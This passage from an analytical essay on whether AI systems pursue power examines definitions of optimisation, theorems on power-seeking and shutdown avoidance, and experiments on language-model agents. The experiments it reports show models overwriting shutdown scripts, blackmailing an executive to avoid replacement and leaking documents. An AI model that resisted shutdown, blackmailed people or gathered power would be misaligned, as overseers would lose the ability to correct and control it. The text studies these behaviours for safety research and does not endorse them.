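Whether a forest fire counts as an optimising system under Flint's definition depends on how we count the forest's possible states. If we describe a forest of 100 trees by listing which have burned, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists and only one in which every tree has burned, so the target looks tiny, and the fire moves towards it from many starting points. But if we count arrangements of atoms, far more of them make smoke and ash than make a forest, so the target may not be smaller than the basin. Flint uses this kind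 of reasoning to deny that the universe is an optimising system as it drifts towards disorder. The intentional stance handles the fire better, because treating a fire as a planner gives wrong predictions. Kenton and colleagues' definition also excludes the fire, because it would spread in the same way even if burning a tree protected its neighbours.

The AI researcher Daniel Filan used the example of a bottle cap against older definitions of optimisation. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle even when the bottle is knocked. The cap isn't an optimising system, because the water starts in the target configuration and a drop that gets out has no tendency to return. It scores 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure because it has only one option. On Soares's definition it wants very little, because it keeps the water in when the bottle is knocked but not when someone unscrews the cap.

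This last verdict requires a way to measure how wide a range of obstacles is. One commenter on Filan's post suggested that a real optimiser succeeds in a much larger set of circumstances than a bottle cap does. Another asked how to count the circumstances, and pointed out that boulders outperform people at some tasks in most circumstances likely to arise. For example, a boulder is better than a human guard at blocking a cave for a thousand years.

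The hardest case is a table that lists, for each chess position, the move that a strong program chose there. Nobody could store such a table for the whole game, but programmers have made them for endings with only a few pieces. If the position is winning, the table wins however the opponent plays, and Soares treats winning against any play as a sign of wanting checkmate. We can also predict the table's moves well by taking the intentional stance. The board, the table and the opponent together move towards checkmate from many positions, and would still do so if someone outside the game shifted a piece, as long as the new position was winning.

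MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the table and the program that filled it the same score, because the score depends only on the policy and both always play the same moves. Kenton and colleagues' definition distinguishes them by how they would respond to a rule change. If stalemate began to count as a win, the table would still avoid it, while a searching program that received the new rule would aim for it. Flint's idea of retargetability also distinguishes them. Changing one sign in the program's scoring could make it try to lose, but getting the table to play that way would mean rewriting it almost entry by entry.

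| Definition | Thermostat | Forest fire | Bottle cap | Chess table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Wants a little | Wants a little | Wants very little | Wants checkmate |
| Dennett | Useful in normal conditions | Mispredicts it | Adds nothing | Useful until the rules change |
| Flint | Optimising system | Depends how we count | Not one | Optimising system |
| Kenton and colleagues | Agent only with its designers | Not an agent | Agent only with its designers | Agent only with the program that filled it |
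| MacDermott and colleagues | Maximum score | High where burning the nearest dry tree is the best move | 0 | Maximum score if each move is the only best one |

Kenton and colleagues' definition matches premise 1 most closely, but it wrongly includes some systems and wrongly excludes others. It allows a system to find out about a change by learning from repeated trials, so a Q-learning robot that is still learning qualifies, although it predicts only reward. Kenton and colleagues also say that a policy whose learning has stopped will in general not be an agent. The Sokoban network, for example, satisfies premise 1 because it compares routes for its boxes. But if the rules changed so that the player could pull boxes, the network would presumably keep planning pushes, because its model of the game is fixed in its weights, and it would therefore fail the definition.

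The definition is harder to apply to a language-model agent. Its weights don't change while it works, but if someone tells it that the "save" command now deletes files, it will probably stop using that command. We could say that its policy has changed, or that it has one fixed policy that responds to messages as well as to files. MacDermott and colleagues raise this problem in general terms. Kenton and colleagues' method needs someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", which set the rules for how other variables behave. The method can find an agent in a model with these labels but none in essentially the same model without them.

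Their own measure has a comparable weakness. If the utility function can depend on a policy's actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because some utility function always rewards exactly what it does. They conclude that there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. A system's score may also be misleadingly low if it pursues something that nobody thought to include among the goals tested.

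Soares could reply that the thermostat and the chess table are poor counterexamples because each handles only one kind of obstacle. Nobody could fill a table with the right response to everything that might go wrong in a five-year project. If a system deals with thousands of unforeseen problems, something in it is very probably working out consequences. This seems right, and it makes broad competence good evidence for premise 1. But that evidence depends on a claim about what happens inside the system, so we still need such a claim. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network could have advantages over measuring its behaviour, because it might reveal which goals would persist in new circumstances. They considered this much less practical at the time, however.

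### The 2023 exchange, three years on

One commenter on Soares's post asked for predictions and offered some, including that AI systems would be able to do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness". The commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels that blinded judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, the commenter gave an 85% chance that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could write such novels.

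The discussion then stalled over what "tool-like" meant. Kokotajlo's side had no agreed test for it either, and one participant thought a precise test was many scientific insights away. The commenter replied that a judge was enough to settle a bet, and suggested asking a random group of AI researchers how much a system seemed to want things. Christiano had similarly asked Soares which task he thought AI could not do before it wanted things.

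AI has since become much better at long tasks. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the measure, the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

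The pattern is similar in software work. In January 2026, the most capable model on one set of programming tasks could complete about half of those that take a human expert five hours. A forecaster expected that task length to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the forecast already seemed "clearly too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

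Soares can claim that ability and wanting have risen together. To finish a freelance project, an agent has to recover from failed commands, missing files and its own mistakes, and return each time to what the client asked for. By his definition this is wanting, and agents do much more of it than they did in 2023. But if agents complete long tasks by returning to the target, and that is also what wanting means, their scores on those tasks could hardly have improved without more wanting.

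The commenter can claim that an agent's target still comes from the client, but the index's scores are weak support for this too, because the index judges only the finished work. The same model can design a logo and later edit a video, and nothing in the scores suggests that it is pursuing some other goal in both. But an agent that delivered an excellent logo and used the client's account to rent servers for itself could get the same score as one that delivered only the logo.

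The case for controllable wants has also weakened somewhat. In 2023, one of its defenders argued that people had designed the scaffolds by hand and could read the models' intermediate goals in their written reasoning, but said this protection would disappear if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the 2023 argument doesn't automatically apply to present agents. Kokotajlo had made the same point about wants becoming harder to see and control.

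To test which side is right, researchers would need to vary the goal as well as the obstacles. They could give one model many unrelated tasks, each with a chance to obtain extra computing power. The extra power would help in half the tasks and make no difference in the rest. An agent whose only goal came from its prompt should take the power mostly when it helps. That result would support the convergence argument for prompted goals without contradicting the commenter's prediction. If the agent also went to some trouble to get power it couldn't use, it would look more like an agent with an aim of its own.

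The tasks where power doesn't help are essential because of a theorem by MacDermott and colleagues. If a system's decisions affect its goal only through something else, the system will score at least as high for pursuing that other thing as for pursuing the goal. A company agent that serves its owners only through the bank balance will therefore seem to pursue money at least as much as whatever the money is for. No amount of data from that company alone would show whether the agent pursued money for its own sake.

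Even useless power-seeking wouldn't prove that an agent had a lasting aim, since training could have taught it to grab computing power out of habit. Researchers could check this by telling the agent that the extra machines were broken and seeing whether it still took them. They could also replace its instructions halfway through a task and see whether it kept the new ones when it could restore the old ones. Some misbehaviour experiments already put agents in situations like this. Christiano's and Kokotajlo's positions predict the same scores on freelance projects, but an agent with a controllable want should accept the new instructions, while one with the kind of want that Soares fears should restore the old ones.

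## Power-seeking theorems and the step from useful to pursued

Premise 3 of the convergence argument is that power would help bring about the outcomes a system's objective concerns. Omohundro and Bostrom supported it with examples such as the chess robot. Researchers have since tried to support it with theorems, which required them to state exactly what they assume about how a system decides. These assumptions are weaker than one might expect. The system doesn't have to be good at achieving its objective, and in one version only the training process has to respond to what the objective is. Getting from a theorem about most objectives to a prediction about one system is harder.

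### A robot with four possible futures

Suppose a robot can take one of two actions. The first shuts it down for good. The second takes it into a room where it chooses to paint fences, sort screws or water plants from then on. We don't know what the robot values, so we give the four outcomes independent random values between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so a robot that picks the best one has a three in four chance of entering the room, even though nothing in the set-up gives it a desire to keep running.

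*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved general results of this kind for Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states and actions. The current state and the chosen action fix the probability of each possible next state, whatever happened earlier. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, as in Q-learning. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward on average.

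Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state s by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

- V*(s) is the most discounted reward that an agent can expect to collect from s onwards.
- R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can't change it.
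- The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

At the entrance to the room, the robot can choose the best of three values, and the highest of three random numbers between 0 and 1 is 3/4 on average. After shutdown, it gets a single value, which is 1/2 on average. Entering the room therefore counts as seeking power by this measure.

The result depends on which reward functions go into the average. If nearly all of them gave shutdown a high reward, shutdown would be the more powerful state. To avoid choosing which ones to include, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same numbers to different states. The values 10, 6, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the robot's four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and an outcome in the room gets it in the other 18. Any other four distinct numbers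 would give the same split.

In their theorems, "most" reward functions favour power in this sense. They compare it to a vote among the permutations of each reward function, which the option with more possibilities can't lose. For this to work in a larger world, one part of the world has to contain a copy of another, meaning that after relabelling some states, the agent can do everything in the larger part that it could do in the smaller one.

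Their result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to settle in any one state, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which leads to no other state. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real score.

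The long horizon matters because with γ at 0, the robot would look only one step ahead and compare shutdown with the entrance to the room. The two are equally likely to have the higher reward, so the robot would enter only half the time.

### Rules that don't pick the best outcome

The three-in-four result doesn't depend on the robot being optimal, and real systems rarely are. A satisficer accepts any outcome that is good enough. With the values 10, 6, 3 and 1 again, a satisficing robot might choose at random among outcomes worth at least 5. Shutdown has one of the two acceptable values in 12 of the 24 assignments, and the robot picks it half the time in those 12 and never in the rest. It therefore enters the room in three-quarters of cases.

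A symmetry argument covers many more rules. If a rule's choice depends only on the values of the outcomes, then swapping the values of shutdown and watering plants also swaps the chances that the rule picks them. Over all 24 assignments, every outcome gets every value equally often, so the rule must pick each of the four outcomes equally often, and three of those outcomes are in the room.

| How the robot decides | How often it enters the room |
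|---|---|
| Picks the best outcome | 3/4 |
| Picks the worst outcome | 3/4 |
| Picks at random among good enough outcomes | 3/4 |
| Picks an outcome at random and goes there | 3/4 |
| Checks shutdown first and takes it if it is good enough | 1/2 |
| Picks its first action at random | 1/2 |
| Always shuts down | Never |

The satisficer that checks shutdown first gets a different result because its choice depends on where an outcome appears in the list as well as on the outcome's value. The figure of one half applies to the values and threshold above.

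Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version. It covers optimisers, satisficers, agents that minimise their own utility, and agents that draw a few options at random and take the best. They point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. A driver with a random destination has no preferences about where to go but still needs to know the way. So the result requires a system that chooses between outcomes and takes actions that lead to the one it chose. To direct the system by telling it which outcomes are good, we also need its choice to depend on the values of those outcomes.

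The game Montezuma's Revenge shows why the choice has to be between outcomes. The player starts with five possible actions, and we can imagine that all of them except climbing down a ladder lead to death. A player who chooses by assigning values to the actions themselves will usually take one of the other four and die. A player who chooses by assigning values to final outcomes will usually climb down, because staying alive leaves far more outcomes available. Only the second player's choice depends on where actions lead, as premise 1 requires.

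### Retargeting a training process

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision process retargetable if changing its settings can reliably redirect its choices. A process is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, whenever its settings make it favour A, n different permutations of those settings would make it favour B. The permuted settings must all be possible for the process, and no two may coincide. The theorem follows by counting. For every setting that favours A, at least n others favour B, so at least n/(n + 1) of the settings that favour either one favour B. For the robot, n is 3, because the value of shutdown can be swapped with the value of any outcome in the room.

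The settings can be the reward function that developers use in reinforcement learning, rather than an objective inside the system. The process is then the whole of training, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. That policy may use only a table of learned values, as with the delivery and rubbish-collecting robots that learned to press the same off switch. So the theorem can apply to a training process even if premise 1 is false of every system it produces.

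But training can only be redirected towards outcomes that it can find. DQN, an early deep-learning version of Q-learning, explores so poorly that it never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, whatever rewards it gets for the items it collects. Turner and Tadepalli expect that Go-Explore, which explores much better, could be redirected by changing those rewards. They speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

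As with the delivery robot, though, a table of learned values doesn't help a system evaluate opportunities that first appear after training. A theorem can cover these opportunities only if it assumes something about what the system carries over from training.

### Shutdown in an unfamiliar situation

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, make that assumption explicit. They suppose that an agent learns a goal in training, and they represent this goal as a reward function that may differ from the one the developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so getting the coin and reaching the end are both goals compatible with the agent's behaviour. When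 researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The agent then arrives in a state that it never visited in training, where one action shuts it down. The theorem compares two payoffs:

1. Shutdown gives its reward once.
2. The agent can return again and again to some of the other states within reach. With γ at 0.9, a state where it can stay from the next step onwards counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times.
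3. If shutdown is nevertheless the best choice, its reward must be at least ten times that of any such state.
4. If we swap the two rewards, the agent gets the larger one ten times over by staying on, so it avoids shutdown.
5. The swap involves only states that were absent from training, so the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one.

If there are n states that the agent can revisit often enough, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 99% when n is 99.

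Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions this needs: rewards can't be negative, γ must be high, and the agent must be unable to get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Negative rewards can reverse the result. If the agent received −1 per step in every state, staying on forever would give it a discounted total of −10 and shutdown only −1, so it would choose shutdown.

The most doubtful assumption is that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set. Because every rearrangement of rewards over the unseen states stays in the set, this amounts to assuming that training teaches the agent nothing about those states. Real networks generalise. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but it still ran to the end of the level, as it had in training, rather than to an arbitrary place. An agent that accepted shutdown in a thousand offices might do the same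 in the next one, or it might have learned something that only looked like acceptance. We can't tell which from the proportion of compatible goals that favour shutdown.

### Useful, pursued and pursued too far

Thorstad's objection that usefulness doesn't imply pursuit applies to the theorems as well. Thorstad separates three claims, each harder to establish than the last:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
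- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

Most people accept a monthly salary, so Goal Pursuit is true of people, but Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false of nearly all of them because almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad then raises three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues, and he expects many of his points to apply to its successors.

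His first objection is that the theorem supports the wrong conclusion. Avoiding shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that the AI would try. Seeking power in Turner and colleagues' sense doesn't show this either, because an agent that puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals might want to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. He seems right about catastrophe, but resistance to shutdown is one of the behaviours that the convergence argument predicts. It matters even in a system with modest aims, because developers rely on being able to turn a system off and correct it.

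The second objection is that the danger would be easy to remove. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. For the robot, this could mean replacing shutdown with nine outcomes, one for each of nine sheep it might count forever. If all twelve outcomes then get independent random values, the best one is in Dreamland three times in four. Either most agents would go there, in which case developers could offer them a Dreamland, or agents would value its states similarly because they are much alike. In that second case, we could not learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

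A defender should probably accept the second option. Few objectives depend on which sheep a machine counts, while many concern diseases, profits or paperclips, all of which money and energy can affect. That is a good reason to expect power to be useful. But it requires some knowledge of which objectives AI systems are likely to have, and the counting argument was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

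Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so we can't predict what it will do from permutations of those values. In his example, he meets an old lady at a crossing and values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three of the four outcomes are crimes, so three-quarters of the permutations of these values would make him a criminal. But he isn't law-abiding by luck, because his upbringing could not easily have given him those other values. Adding more possible crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making him any more dangerous.

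This is a strong objection to reading "most reward functions" as a probability. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it, noting that designers try to specify good reward functions and that some permutations may be more likely than others. The theorem is better suited to cases where we know almost nothing about how an agent got its objective. How far we are from such a case depends on how reliably training instils the intended values, which the theorem's formal model does not include.

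Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons. The reply shows that a model can understand what is wrong with such a plan. Like the bakery advice, however, it doesn't show which criteria the model would use if it chose its own actions for their consequences.

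### How strong the tendency is

Two papers examine what follows from instrumental rationality alone, without relying on the formalism of reinforcement learning. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the three biases he does find at best weakly support Bostrom's fears. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes part of this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

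A bias towards more choices also need not lead an agent to disempower humanity. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that doing so might close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is convergent. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he considers agents that maximise expected utility and have randomly generated utility functions. He describes a position by the set of lotteries it makes available, where a lottery is a probability for each final outcome. One position is more powerful than another if its set is larger, and how reliably agents prefer it depends on what "larger" means:

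- If the larger set contains everything in the smaller one and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. This would be the robot's position if it could still shut itself down after entering the room. Entering would then be strictly better three times in four and equally good otherwise. A robot that broke ties at random would enter seven times in eight.
- If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money might if it made the agent more effective at anything it tried, a random agent is virtually certain to choose it. It would even pay some price or run some risk to do so.

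Many real choices fit neither description, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will prefer. His proof applies to a case with four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a chance of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

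An agent satisfied with any outcome but one gets 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second, while an agent satisfied with only one outcome gets 1/3 and 1/2. Which position counts as more powerful therefore depends on how easily the agent is satisfied.

Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when doing so is costly. We can work this out for the robot if entering the room costs it some amount c, on the same scale as the values. If the room contains n outcomes and all values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that entering is worthwhile is

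n/(n + 1) − c + cⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)

| Cost of entering | Room with 3 outcomes | Room with 99 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 49% |

The chance that the robot enters the room never exceeds 1 − c, however large the room is, because the robot won't give up c to enter if shutdown is worth more than 1 − c to it. A theorem based on counting options can show that nearly every objective would benefit from power that requires no sacrifice, even though robots with half of those objectives would decline it if it required a moderate one.

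However, nearly every agent that maximises expected utility would find a good chance of near-absolute power attractive, unless pursuing it required large sacrifices or the alternative was already very good. Near-absolute power means the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. In a world of many rivals, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything like it, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence. He also notes that one agent's power isn't always another's loss. If a group of friends is so deferential that everyone would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. They come into conflict only if they want different things and won't give way.

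An agent might also have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. Tarsney accepts that no goal would then be certain to attract every agent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so a weaker tendency to seek power could remain. Developers who train a system to accept oversight are trying to make the aversion more likely, and if they succeed, this reasoning no longer applies to their system.

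### The employee who could steal ten million dollars

Premise 4, that the gain from seeking power outweighs the costs and the system's other motives, needs an account of what an agent compares when it decides. Carlsmith gives one in the 2025 essay, where he treats the decision as a choice between the best plan for seizing power and the best alternative. An employee is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. She believes she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Besides her chance of success, four things matter:

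- Satisfaction: how happy she is with her job and the life she will have if she doesn't steal.
- Ambition: how much she wants $10 million on those terms.
- Inhibition: how much she minds the lying and stealing it would take.
- Failure aversion: how much she wants to avoid ending up as someone who tried and failed, and perhaps got caught.

Carlsmith doesn't combine these into a formula, but a rough one shows how they interact. If p is her chance of success, she steals when

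p × ambition − (1 − p) × failure aversion − inhibition > satisfaction

Suppose she values her present life at 40, getting the money at 100 and failing at −60, and subtracts 20 for her reluctance to steal. If stealing is as likely to succeed as to fail, its expected value is 50 − 30 − 20 = 0, which is less than 40, so she keeps her job. Goal Realization is true of her because the money would still be useful to her, but she doesn't pursue it.

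If a flaw in the payment system raises her chance of success to 99%, stealing has a value of about 78 and she goes ahead, although her values haven't changed. If her reluctance to steal were 70, that value would be about 28 and she would still refuse. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes between preventing such behaviour by shaping an agent's motivations and by shaping its options. Society uses both against theft, and he thinks writers on AI safety have paid too much attention to the extreme cases in which prevention depends entirely on one of them.

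The same framework explains why earlier writers found the argument convincing. They mostly imagined a superintelligent system that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system would have little reason to fear failure. It could also look for a path that avoided whatever it minded doing, so its inhibitions would restrain it less. Even a slight preference for a world it controlled over the best alternative would then be enough to motivate a takeover.

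In his earlier report, Carlsmith was sympathetic to the view that strategically aware planners with problematic objectives would act on their incentives to seek power. In the later essay, he thinks it is much less clear that the incentives would favour seeking power overall, even for superintelligent agents.

### Answers from defenders

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend the argument against an objection that Sharadin raises in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024). The objection is that whether an action promotes a goal depends on what we compare it with. A great deal of power may be better than none, but it needn't be better than a moderate amount, especially once we count the drawbacks. More specialised actions might also serve the goal better than seeking power in general.

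Their first reply is that disempowering humanity should be easy for a system far superior to people, so the system would give up little and gain a great deal. Carlsmith also finds the argument simplest in this situation. The reply answers the objection only for such systems, and only if they don't mind what disempowerment would do to people. A system that did mind would still have a strong reason not to disempower them, even if doing so were easy.

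They also expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, which have no limits in time or space. An example is "maximise pleasure", as opposed to "have fun tonight". Extra power stops being useful much sooner when the goal is limited. A system that has to keep one greenhouse warm this winter gains a lot from a spare heater and almost nothing from a power station. A system whose goal is to have as many warm greenhouses as possible gains from one power station and then from another. The step from moderate to extreme power-seeking is therefore much shorter for a system with an open-ended goal.

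They reply to the point about specialised actions that an agent can do more than one thing. Drinking water may be the most important way for people to stay alive, but people also look after their health in less effective ways. A system that can carry out many actions at once could pursue its goal directly while also gathering power, and some plans might do both. This seems plausible when gathering the extra power takes little effort. But if it risks getting the system shut down, it could also jeopardise the direct plan.

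They reply to Gallow that his paper mostly concerns single decisions, while they expect dangerous cases to involve sequences of decisions, where power gained early can pay off later. They do not think his brief treatment of sequences contradicts the convergence thesis.

Tarsney offers a different defence, arguing that the probabilities don't need to be high, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker than the claim that such agents will seek power by default, and it depends on how likely the agent is to have goals we didn't intend.

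Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not claim to have established the argument, which they think would take extensive empirical evidence. They also accept that misaligned systems with closed-ended goals may be less prone to extreme forms of power-seeking than people have assumed. They suggest research on how to constrain such goals as one possible way to reduce takeover risk.

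## What experiments on language-model agents show

The power-seeking theorems don't show whether any existing system chooses power because of what power would lead to. Researchers have begun to look for this in language-model agents by giving them a task and an opportunity to avoid shutdown, take resources or mislead the people in charge. Many agents take the opportunity at least some of the time. But an agent might disable a shutdown script because it has worked out that shutdown would end its task, because its instructions were unclear, or because the situation resembles stories in which a computer fights back. Premise 1, that the system selects actions for their predicted consequences, requires reasoning like the first of these, which the early experiments could rarely detect.

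### Shutdown scripts and blackmail

In tests first published in 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research asked leading models to solve a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a message that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Some did so by overwriting the script. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable of the thirteen models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

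This design can detect wanting in Soares's behaviourist sense, because the model meets an obstacle and gets around it. It also shows some ability to plan, since the model has to find the script and change it. It can't show that the model changed the script because shutdown would keep it from finishing its task. A model trained on thousands of programming tasks may have learned to work around any script that blocks its progress, much as the delivery robot learned to press its switch.

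In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues tested sixteen models in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, an AI assistant read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that afternoon. Models from several developers threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents when the company's new direction conflicted with their assigned goal.

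In their written reasoning, the models sometimes argued that their removal would harm the company and sometimes simply asserted that "self-preservation is critical". In the same experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test (cited in Zhang, Li and colleagues, *SurvAIval*, 2026).

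The researchers didn't control what the model believed, so their result doesn't show that believing the stakes are real makes the model behave worse. A model that has begun to write a tense drama may be more likely to write both that the danger is real and that it will send the threat. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues told some agents that they were in an evaluation, and the rate of self-preserving behaviour fell only from 68% to 60%.

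One version of the blackmail scenario comes close to testing premise 1. Anthropic's researchers gave the model no explicit goal and told it, through emails, that its replacement had the same priorities and performed better. A model that pursued only the company's success would have had no reason to resist the replacement, yet most models still blackmailed the executive. Some wrote that they doubted the description of the new system, so they may have been planning on the assumption that it might be false. Others reasoned that because they had served the company well, shutting them down must be bad for it, which doesn't follow.

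The scenario also left the model few alternatives. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, notes that harmful action was the only option that would preserve the model's goal, so the experiment may have elicited ordinary problem-solving. When only one route is open, we can't observe whether a system chooses routes by where they lead. The review also points out that the scenarios are sudden crises, so they don't test slower strategies, such as hiding an ability or accumulating resources long before anyone threatens a shutdown.

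### Unclear instructions and familiar stories

The models Palisade tested had instructions to finish the problems, then received a message that made finishing impossible. If they resisted shutdown because they didn't know which instruction took priority, clearer instructions should stop them, so Palisade tried adding some. With a prompt to allow shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when Palisade explained that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when Palisade told it that this instruction outranked "literally any other instruction".

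In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini that allowing shutdown mattered more than the problems, and that they could comply by continuing to run the command. All three complied every time, even when the message added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. Resistance also disappeared when the team used the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers.

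These results count against a strong general aim of staying in operation, because a model with that aim should have resisted being wiped whether or not any maths problems remained. They are much weaker evidence about planning. Suppose a model resists shutdown because it has worked out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing the problems. That model would also comply when clearly told to put shutdown first, because the instruction changes its objective, and after submitting its answers, because it has then achieved its objective. The convergence argument can apply to a goal that comes from a prompt, and an agent that preserves itself only until it has finished an assigned task would be an example.

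In about a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply at once under the original instructions, its written reasoning included speculation that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge. A model that acted on that belief would still be choosing its action by predicting results, but it would misunderstand what the user wanted. This matters for safety because a developer can correct a misunderstanding more easily than an aim that the system will defend. But the instructions that worked here may not help in a situation that no one thought to mention in a prompt.

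Another explanation is that models imitate what they have read. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) observes that training data contains many human schemes to deceive people and gain power. It compares a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. We can't tell from the performance what the actor wants or how the actor will behave offstage.

This comparison leaves open whether the model plans while performing. An actor who improvises a clever robbery has to work out how to get past the guards, and a model with access to real tools could carry out the robbery. So premise 1 could be true of the performance even if the objective belongs to a character. But a discovered affair followed by a threat is a stock plot, and a model could continue it without working anything out. An opportunity that rarely appears in fiction, such as an obscure setting in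 a billing system, would be a better test of whether the model plans.

The explanations predict different things when the researchers change the scenario:

| Change | Planning for the assigned goal predicts | Unclear instructions predict | A familiar story predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown clearly has priority | Compliance, if the model adopts this priority | Compliance | Some resistance | Compliance in nearly all runs with the strongest wording |
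| The task is already finished | Compliance | Compliance | Some resistance | Full compliance in the three models tested |
| A better replacement has the same goal | No blackmail | No blackmail | Blackmail | Most models blackmailed |

The results of the maths experiments therefore fit planning or confusion better than imitation, but the blackmail is more consistent with imitation or a separate aim of survival. The two behaviours need not have the same explanation.

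Summerfield and colleagues also criticise how researchers report such results. They compare this reporting to that of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Observers were excited when the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but they had no estimate of how often apt combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

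Their main AI example is the story that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test designed to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. They also think menacing cover stories can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might alternate between them. Nobody would call this an existential risk, but it has the same structure as a model alternating between finishing its work and shutting down.

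This is a good argument against inferring a motive from a single transcript, but a weaker one against a result like Palisade's, which comes from many runs with varied instructions. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 did try to cheat at chess in one study, because it attempted to rewrite the position in 74% of games. They objected that the study's researchers had also counted merely unexpected moves as cheating.

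### Power-seeking during training

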